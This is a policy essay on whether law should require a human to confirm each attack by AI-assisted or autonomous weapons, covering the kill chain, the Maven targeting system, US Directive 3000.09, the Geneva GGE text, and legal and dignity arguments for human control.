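# Requiring a human decision before high-stakes autonomous action, with military targeting as the case

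## How a strike is decided and what the law asks of the people deciding

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, pick a weapon and order the attack. Artificial intelligence now does part of this work, mostly through decision-support systems, which find, rank or propose targets but leave the order to strike to a person. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and engages targets without further human action, though states still argue over the exact legal definition. An engagement is one use of force against a target, such as one missile fired or one drone strike. Confirmation is a person's approval of a particular engagement, which does not happen without it. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about when the law should require confirmation, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how many human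 decisions already come between sighting a target and striking it.

### One strike from start to finish

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the US invasion of Iraq, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course for the site at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the site was a large crater, as Benitez recounts in *It's About Time* (2017). US soldiers captured Hussein alive that December. The strike was fast and the bombs fell where the crew sent them, but that could not make up for a doubtful sighting.

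The US Air Force divides a strike like this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call the sequence the kill chain. Its wording grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that US forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what people do at each step. The best public account of what the software does is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, and the data company Palantir is its lead software contractor.

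To find a target, commanders first decide which kinds of target matter and where to point drones, satellites and radars. Analysts then look for something that fits. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven's image-recognition models now scan live video and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. The models are appealing because there is so much material to review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

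A box on a screen marks only a possible target. To fix it, staff turn more sensors on the object and establish what it is and exactly where it is. US Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends, judged for example from its path relative to friendly troops. Software helps by combining radar, video, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version of Maven used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Analysts are still responsible for validating the software's labels, a review that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. Much of the later dispute is about how much checking a quick review allows.

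Tracking means keeping sensors on the target and updating the estimate of how long it will stay exposed. If the sensors lose the target, the staff go back to fixing it, and sometimes to finding it again. Image-recognition software can keep producing detections for as long as the feed lasts. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take in thousands of those detections and pick out patterns over time, according to a former Maven technology chief whom CSIS cites.

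The step the Air Force calls "target" includes two decisions, which weapon to use and whether to approve the strike. Staff in the air operations centre check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use violence) and the no-strike list. They also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. The target step is often the longest. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons within reach, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. Older programs estimate collateral damage, and *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes one named DCiDE.

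The rank of the person who approves a strike varies. Under US Air Force doctrine, the commander of the whole joint force can delegate the authority to the air commander, who can pass it to the director of the operations centre or lower. Aircrews sometimes receive it, with conditions they must meet before releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, the authority stays above the joint force commander. Approving can take little physical effort. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes trials of Palantir's software in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link.

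To engage a target, someone confirms that it is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Software can shorten this step too. A Palantir representative told Rozouvan of a case in which the platform sent its message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. This is a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of what militaries can buy than of what they routinely do.

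In the last step, assessment, sensors record the result, Maven displays it, and staff decide whether to strike again. Video of a collapsed building does not show who was inside. Ekelhof notes that civilian harm may not be apparent after an air attack and that establishing it might require people on the ground.

The six steps above describe dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the day's plan. Deliberate targeting is slower. Ekelhof, who interviewed or spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes NATO's process. The alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets. Analysts study how the enemy's systems work, sometimes for months. Staff check the intelligence, and legal and political advisers review individual targets at a board, where the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. Planners assign aircraft only after that, and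 the find-to-assess sequence falls within the fifth of the six phases in NATO's targeting cycle. A person may therefore have approved a target well before any weapon is in the air.

Software has sped all of this up. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before it. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though planners had probably prepared many of them in advance. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Stanley told Congress that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, Stanley said that coordinating targeting across the Middle East had gone from taking weeks to taking hours, so "seconds"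 is unlikely to describe the whole process.

These figures measure output and do not include a rate of mistaken targets. The US Air Force warns in its doctrine that when staff rush, they give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, may use a weapon poorly suited to the job, and run a higher risk of collateral damage. Commanders have to weigh these problems against the risk of losing the target or leaving their own troops exposed.

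### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when a weapon is ready to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, links them to the Pentagon's categories.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. The primer's example is the "fire and forget" guided missile. The American Javelin is one such missile. A soldier chooses a tank, locks the Javelin onto it and pulls the trigger, and the missile then steers itself the rest of the way.

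With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. It can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check for a kill on its own, as Ekelhof describes. The sailor supervising it can veto an attack but has little time to do so when a missile is seconds away.

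With a human out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. The Israeli Harpy drone is the standard example. In autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for radar emissions that match an onboard library, then flies at the source and attacks, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The people who launch a Harpy still decide on an area and a type of target, but they do so hours ahead, without knowing which radar it will hit or what will be beside it.

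Phrases such as "in the loop" describe who can permit or stop an engagement, not how well that person understands it. An officer is in the loop whether they approve a machine's proposal after a glance or after studying the site for a week.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought, including who and what a force may attack. Three of its duties govern almost every strike. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon or time, warning people where circumstances allow, and calling off the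 attack if the situation changes.

Each duty mixes questions of fact with questions of value, in different proportions.

| Duty | Judgement of fact | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the building a barracks or a school? Is the man fighting, wounded or surrendering? | Small in clear cases; larger where a civilian's help to fighters may or may not count as taking part in the fighting |
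| Proportionality | How many civilians are within reach of the blast? What will destroying the target achieve? | Is that much harm excessive for that much advantage? |
| Precautions | Is another weapon, angle or time available? Has anything changed since the last look? | How much delay, or danger to one's own troops, is worth accepting to protect civilians? |

If an ammunition store stands beside a block of flats, software might estimate that one bomb will kill five residents, and that a smaller one will kill two but leave half the ammunition intact. Someone can later check these predictions against what happened. Whether five deaths are excessive for that store is a different kind of question, which better sensors cannot settle. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, which leaves room for two careful officers to disagree. *The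 law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, a book chapter on AI and IHL, describes many of these rules as open-textured and highly dependent on context, and argues that the technology is already changing IHL.

Some writers conclude that people must make all of these judgements. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that the rules call for value judgements that numbers and technical indicators cannot replace. The argument is strong for proportionality but weaker for much of distinction, since whether a truck carries rockets is a matter of fact, and a good sensor may settle it better than a tired analyst. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), states seem to agree that machines may support the judgements behind all three duties, but not without limit. Participants at its workshop gave four reasons for a limit: some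 rules address humans specifically, nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, some judgements do not translate into technical indicators, and unlimited reliance on machines would conflict with the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience.

Lawyers also dispute whether the duties apply to the weapon or to the person using it. Roorda, in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), argues that no rule requires a machine to tell soldiers from civilians or to calculate proportionality. On this view, the effects of the decision to attack must be lawful, and a human must judge in what circumstances to let a particular system operate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise holds that distinction is fundamentally a rule about how weapons are used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) accepts that users have duties but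 argues that the law also already prohibits any weapon that its user cannot reliably direct at a military objective. It says this ban may cover systems whose workings the user cannot understand or predict.

Both positions require a human to judge the attack, but they disagree about how far in advance a human can make that judgement and still have it apply to the attack that takes place. For example, a commander may be right at noon that an area holds only enemy radars, but a bus may have parked beside one by six o'clock.

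### Old automation and new software

The Phalanx, which can fire by itself, has been on US warships since about 1980. The Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences can also run the whole sequence from search to kill assessment. Dozens of militaries use such defences, and few people object to them. None of these weapons required machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. CSIS points out that traditional programming is enough even for a Harpy. In November 2012 the United States issued the first national policy on autonomy in weapons. It was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes its list of causes, which includes human error, coding errors, jamming and decoys. States agreed in 2013 to take up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and began talks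 in Geneva the next year. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they gave their expert group two years to draft an instrument, without settling whether it will be binding.

Software that recognises and ranks targets in varied settings is new. Older weapons such as the Phalanx and the Harpy have narrower targets. The Phalanx targets fast objects coming at the ship, the Harpy targets radar signals on its list, and few civilian things resemble either. Maven processes images, signals and documents from whole countries, where a military truck can look like a delivery truck and a headquarters like an office. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in that war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

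US commanders answer worries about AI in the kill chain by distinguishing AI that supports the chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. But people can exercise control at many points along the chain. The Netherlands has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider this too permissive and doubt that any one formula can suit every weapon and use. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

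A commander can approve a strike when a building is added to the target list, an operations officer can approve it when the bomber turns towards the building, and the pilot can approve it just before releasing the weapon. Later decisions use more recent information but leave less time to consider it. A rule requiring human approval therefore needs to specify which of these steps it covers.

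## When AI recommends a target and when it decides

A law could specify the exact step at which a person must approve a strike and still leave open how much that person decides. Software may have narrowed thousands of buildings down to one before a person reviews the choice, or it may only steer a missile towards a target a soldier chose. Three hypothetical cases show the range.

In a headquarters, a decision-support system gives an officer a ranked list of forty buildings, and the officer approves or rejects each one in about twenty seconds. Near the front, a pilot watches a truck through a drone's camera for four minutes, sees soldiers unloading mortar rounds, and locks the drone onto the truck. The drone then steers itself for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Further along the front, a crew sends a drone over an area ten kilometres square for two hours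 to attack any tank its software detects.

All three have real counterparts. Maven ranks targets. The American Switchblade 600 can lose contact with its operator and keep pursuing the target the operator selected, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The same article cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

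### Does the weapon fire if nobody acts?

The simplest test is whether a strike on a particular target goes ahead if nobody does anything. If it does, the software has decided, and otherwise it has only recommended the strike. This formal test separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop. An inspector can often apply it by looking at the weapon's design, without knowing what the operator was thinking.

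The answer depends on when the test is applied. Every weapon needs someone to launch it, and a Javelin missile will still hit its tank if the soldier walks away after firing. The test therefore has to apply just before a person or software selects the particular target. At that point, the pilot's drone will not strike unless the pilot locks it onto something, and no building on the list will be struck unless the officer approves it, but the tank-hunting drone is already in the air and will attack without further human action.

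Whether an AI system recommends a target or decides on one can also depend on a setting. The US company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can run a whole mission while one person supervises. In a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target. It is hard for outsiders to know which setting a force used. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

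A more serious weakness of the formal test is that it checks only whether a person approved, not what that person contributed to the decision. Phrases such as "human in the loop" have the same weakness.

Engineers have long preferred a scale of automation to a single line between recommending and deciding. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 5 it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it will do and acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. The formal test draws its line between levels 5 and 6, so it treats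 a computer that offers ten options and one that seeks approval for a single option as the same kind of adviser.

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a system separately on four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This suits targeting well, because a system can automate nearly all of the analysis and none of the firing. But the levels still describe the computer's share of the work, so a system can be rated level 5 whether the person spends an hour on the decision or a second.

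### A credit score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a civilian version of this problem in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret, arguing that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. SCHUFA was right by the formal test, because the bank decides whether to grant the loan.

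EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a person's credit score, that is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in agreeing or refusing a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a poor score. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Applicants would then have to seek an explanation from the bank, which generally did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA would not have to give one.

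The ruling does not bind armed forces, and the court did not specify how strong the reliance has to be. But its reasoning applies to a target list. If the people who receive a machine's output nearly always follow it, most of the decision is made when the machine produces that output, even if a person approves it afterwards.

### Five questions about the person who approves

Applied to targeting, this approach means looking at the approving person's situation as well as the weapon's design. Five questions cover most of it.

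1. What happens by default? This is the formal test, and it still matters because radio links fail and people get tired. If a strike needs approval, a missed message means no strike. If a person has only a veto, a missed message means a strike.

2. How much time does the person have? Human Rights Watch told states in May 2025 that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it, as Varella (2025) records in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. The time needed depends on what there is to check. A sailor supervising a Phalanx has to know whether a fast object is a missile. An officer considering a house has to know who is inside, and twenty seconds is too short to find out. Israeli intelligence officers described a similar pace in Gaza to +972 Magazine in 2024.

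3. Does the person have information that does not come from the machine? An officer who sees only a score and a summary may notice that they contradict each other, but has no way to notice that the software attached the wrong phone to the wrong address. A live picture of the building might reveal the mistake, and so might a call to troops nearby.

4. Can the person refuse without penalty? Guidance from EU data protection authorities holds that human oversight counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer may have that authority on paper and still hesitate to use it, for example if a commander wants a written reason for every rejection and none for an approval.

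5. How often does the person refuse? A low number is ambiguous, because a very accurate machine and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can produce the same record. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and reviewers reject five. If investigators later find that 50 of the proposals were wrong, at least 45 errors got through. If only four were wrong, the reviewers may have done well. An armed force that does not measure its software's errors cannot interpret its own refusal rate.

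Commanders may fairly object that they have always approved targets on other people's word. A general who signs off on an analyst's recommendation often has no independent information either, and nobody says that the analyst ordered the strike. The five questions can also produce unflattering answers about an all-human staff. But a general can ask an analyst how they know something, an analyst can raise doubts unprompted, and one analyst cannot produce forty targets in a morning.

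The functional test is harder to use than the formal one because it requires examining the shift logs, training and habits of a particular headquarters. The same software might therefore only recommend targets in one unit and effectively decide them in another. Governments that want a rule they can apply before buying a weapon have mostly written definitions closer to the formal test.

### The three US categories

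The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets.

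A weapon's category affects how it gets approved. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons, including those that strike objects such as missiles to defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks.

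The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), written for the Geneva talks, explains that US definitions focus on whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. A Harpy therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even though its technology dates from the early 1990s, while a far more advanced system that waits for an operator does not.

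The directive's 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it provides a route for approving weapons that need no operator input after activation. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the 2023 text.

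Much depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of enemy tanks, and it excludes a general class of target or a particular model of tank. Just Security raises the hypothetical case of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are attacking the group that a person selected or choosing targets from a class. The directive does not specify how far apart the tanks can scatter before the original decision no longer covers them.

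The directive does not cover decision-support software that is not itself a weapon system. For the ranked list, the Pentagon would classify the bomb or missile but not the program that chose the buildings. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive. The paper responds to a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

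### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on autonomous weapons under the CCW, adopted one by consensus, but calls it a working characterisation and leaves it open to change. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and other components "operating together" in a combination that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without the system's operators intervening.

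The group argued for years over these verbs. It dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The United States wanted the word because it excludes old contact mines, which explode when touched, without identifying anything. Varella reports that Austria objected that, with "identify" included, the text would cover only one of the five loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) in the chair's background paper.

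Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks the argument over verbs missed the point. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues that people and machines share the long processes of identifying and selecting targets, even when the weapon is autonomous. Before a Harpy takes off, people have classed hostile radars as military objectives, compiled the library of signals and set how close a match has to be. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, calls the resulting set of conditions a target profile. The weapon then establishes whether a particular emitter fits the profile. Sari calls this step individuation, and it is the one people cannot complete in advance when they leave the choice of target to the weapon. They may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, for example, without knowing whether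 a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher.

Shortly before adoption, the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript, which is not an official record. On that understanding, a weapon is outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined "a specific group of targets", such as a formation they have identified. It is inside if they have set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack. This distinction is very close to the US one, and the scattered tanks pose the same problem for it.

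The chair's explanation of "is capable of" differs even more from the US approach. He said that the words apply to everything after them and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. The group had considered proposals to use those tests but had not adopted them. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. A drone that could select and attack targets on its own, but which the air force intends to use only with an operator selecting each target, could therefore avoid the Pentagon's senior review and still be a lethal autonomous weapon system under the Geneva text. The rest of that text's provisions on human judgement and control apply to weapons covered by paragraph 25, though the paragraph does not make those weapons illegal.

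The words "operating together" widen the scope too. The December 2025 draft, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that the weapon needed each part to work. The chair told delegates that the new phrase has the same meaning, but Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, doubts it. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the components that spot and strike a target can change from hour to hour, and Sari suggests that the new wording, read literally, may cover any component that could contribute. On that reading, a decision-support system could become part of an autonomous weapon if someone connected it to armed drones that could act on its output without approval.

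States accepted the paragraph with different expectations. The ICRC had called the July draft's version "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is only descriptive.

### The three cases compared

Applying the functional test to the three cases requires a few more details. Suppose the officer with the list sees only the software's score and summary, has to justify each rejection in writing, and has rejected six of the last thousand buildings. Suppose the pilot is free to break off, lets about one vehicle in three go, and flies a drone that has no mode for finding its own targets. Finally, suppose the crew of the tank-hunting drone cannot see what its sensors detect.

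| | Ranked list | Drone locked onto a truck | Drone hunting any tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No strike | No strike until the pilot locks on | Strike |
| Time for the person | About 20 seconds | Four minutes | None once the drone has found a tank |
| Information from outside the software | None | The pilot's own view of the truck and the soldiers | None about the particular tank |
| Freedom to refuse | On paper; each refusal costs effort | Yes | Only before launch |
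| Refusals | 6 in 1,000 | About 1 in 3 | None possible |
| Formal answer | Software recommends | Person decides | Software decides |
| US directive | Does not cover the list software | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| GGE paragraph 25 | Outside, unless the system can also strike without approval | Outside | Inside |
| Functional answer | Software mostly decides | Person decides | Software decides, within limits people set |

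The formal and functional tests give the same result for both drones but different results for the list. The officer can stop any of the forty strikes but has little basis for choosing which to stop, so a software mistake will usually lead to a mistaken strike. The official definitions address this case the least.

The tank-hunting drone is harder to classify, because its crew did choose the type of target, the area and the two hours. The US directive requires limits of this kind. In a commentary on it for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. If the area is empty steppe and every tank in it belongs to the enemy, the crew's judgement at launch may hold up better than the officer's forty quick approvals, so leaving the decision to software isn't necessarily worse.

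If the crew had a video link and eight seconds to call off each attack, the Pentagon would probably class the drone as operator-supervised, which still counts as autonomous. In practice, the person watching the link would be in much the same position as the officer with the list, with only seconds to judge a machine's choice. The two cases would differ most if nobody was paying attention, because the drone would still attack the tank but no one would bomb the building.

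## The case for requiring a person to confirm every attack

A law that required a person to confirm every attack would forbid the tank-hunting drone. It would permit the ranked list, unless it also specified how carefully the officer had to check. The best-known campaigners for human control want something close to this rule for attacks on people, but not for every attack on an object.

### What each group asks for

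Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of some 270 civil society groups, wants a treaty with two bans, which it sets out in *Our policies*. The first would cover autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Such control requires a person to understand the weapon and the situation, make the decision and be able to intervene. Examples of banned weapons are one whose area or running time nobody can limit, and one that could switch to a new type of target in mid-mission without human approval. The second ban would cover every system that uses sensors to target humans, "even when used with human control". Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, subject to rules meant to keep them under meaningful human control.

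Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition and wants the same two bans. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also calls for a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, by police as well as armies. It suggests basing the rules for permitted weapons on what operators understand, whether they can intervene, and limits on area, time and type of target.

These demands amount to requiring confirmation for attacks on people, because if no weapon may select a human target by itself, a person has to select each one. They require less for an attack on a tank. A commander might meet them by confining a drone to a small area for an hour, without approving the specific tank it attacks.

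The ICRC is more permissive and would not require a human supervisor to approve each shot. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), its legal expert Laurent Gisel says the aim for autonomous weapons is "not to prohibit them all" but to ban some categories and restrict others. One ban would cover weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other, as worded in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, but not a hotel where troops are spending the night. The ICRC also wants limits on duration, area and number of strikes, no civilians nearby, and a supervisor who can step in.

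Some soldiers come closer to supporting a true confirmation rule, at least for close ground combat. Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that in such combat software should inform the person who decides and never replace them. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes judgement that more data and computing power will not supply.

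The story is weak evidence for requiring confirmation, because a person confirmed that attack, with three sources in agreement, and was wrong. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His experience is better evidence that confirmation makes responsibility clear, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and nobody had to work out who should answer for it.

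| | Attacks on people | Attacks on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | Ban weapons that choose human targets | Allow autonomous weapons under meaningful human control |
| ICRC | Ban weapons that choose human targets | Ban unpredictable weapons; limit the rest to objects military by nature, away from civilians |
| Ramos | Require human authorisation in close ground combat | Accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude and on the open ocean |

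These are goals for a treaty, and the campaigners have been willing to start with less. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt a draft that lacked the ban on targeting people. She said changes such as adding it could wait for negotiations.

### The legal argument

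The argument from the law of war runs as follows.

1. An attack is lawful only if a person has judged that the target is military and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive for the expected military advantage.
2. Harm and advantage depend on the particular target, place and moment.
3. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, or exactly where or when.
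4. Therefore nobody can make the required judgement unless a person confirms each attack once the target is known.

The ICRC defends the first three steps but not the fourth. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must ensure that every strike the weapon could make, throughout its area and running time, would be lawful. This requirement is strict, but a commander can meet it in advance if the limits on the weapon are tight enough.

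Commanders already judge attacks whose details they cannot see. In *Robots and respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) gives the example of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and is unlikely to know who will die there. The law requires the officer to make a reasonable forecast of the attack's effects, but not to check the target again just before the strike.

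Defenders of confirmation can reply that the officer has at least chosen a place. Analysts can study that building, count the flats next door and find out when the street is busy. A crew that sends a drone to search a hundred square kilometres has no single place to study. This is a fair reply, but the difference is one of degree, and a stretch of empty steppe may hold fewer unknowns than one office block in a city.

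How reliable a forecast is depends mostly on the target. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine and is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. The other looks for ordinary utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and could easily hit a family fleeing in a similar truck. Unlike the submarine, a truck may stop being a military object as soon as the soldiers get out.

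Forecasts about people are the least reliable. A soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and armies have no single agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk. Sensor data may look much the same whether a soldier is laying down a rifle or about to shoulder it. A commander cannot know at launch that everyone the weapon finds will still be fighting. The legal argument therefore makes a good case for confirming attacks on people, provided that the person confirming can see the targets shortly before the strike, because targets could surrender or be wounded after an earlier approval.

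The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may already require a force to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. On this reading, confirmation is sometimes compulsory even without a new treaty. But the duty applies only where a person has the time and information to reduce that harm, so it cannot support a rule for every attack.

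### The dignity argument

Better sensors might one day remove the basis for the legal argument, but Human Rights Watch makes another that would apply even to a weapon that never struck the wrong target.

1. Killing a person is compatible with human dignity only if whoever decides on it understands the worth of a human life.
2. A machine cannot understand this, because it cannot suffer, die or lose anyone.
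3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human decides on that person's death.
4. Therefore killing people in this way violates their dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) describes autonomous targeting as "converting people into data, to be sensed, sorted and attacked by a machine". Human Rights Watch relies heavily on Christof Heyns, the late UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Heyns objected that handing the decision to machines leaves no moment to deliberate "in those cases where it may be feasible". That qualification allows for fighting that moves too fast for anyone to deliberate.

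Critics object that an artillery shell understands nothing either. Defenders of the requirement answer that a shell makes no choice, because the gunner has already made it. But critics can say the same of the drone, because its commander had already decided to kill anyone in a certain area who matched a certain description.

Sparrow addresses this problem more candidly than most supporters of a ban. He thinks the strongest form of the dignity argument depends on regarding the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people who die, and it is no weaker than the relationship between a missile officer and strangers 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow then appeals to conventions about what expresses contempt. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses.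 He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, and takes this to mean that most people think sending a robot after someone treats them like vermin. He admits that this makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons would like, but considers it strong enough to support a treaty.

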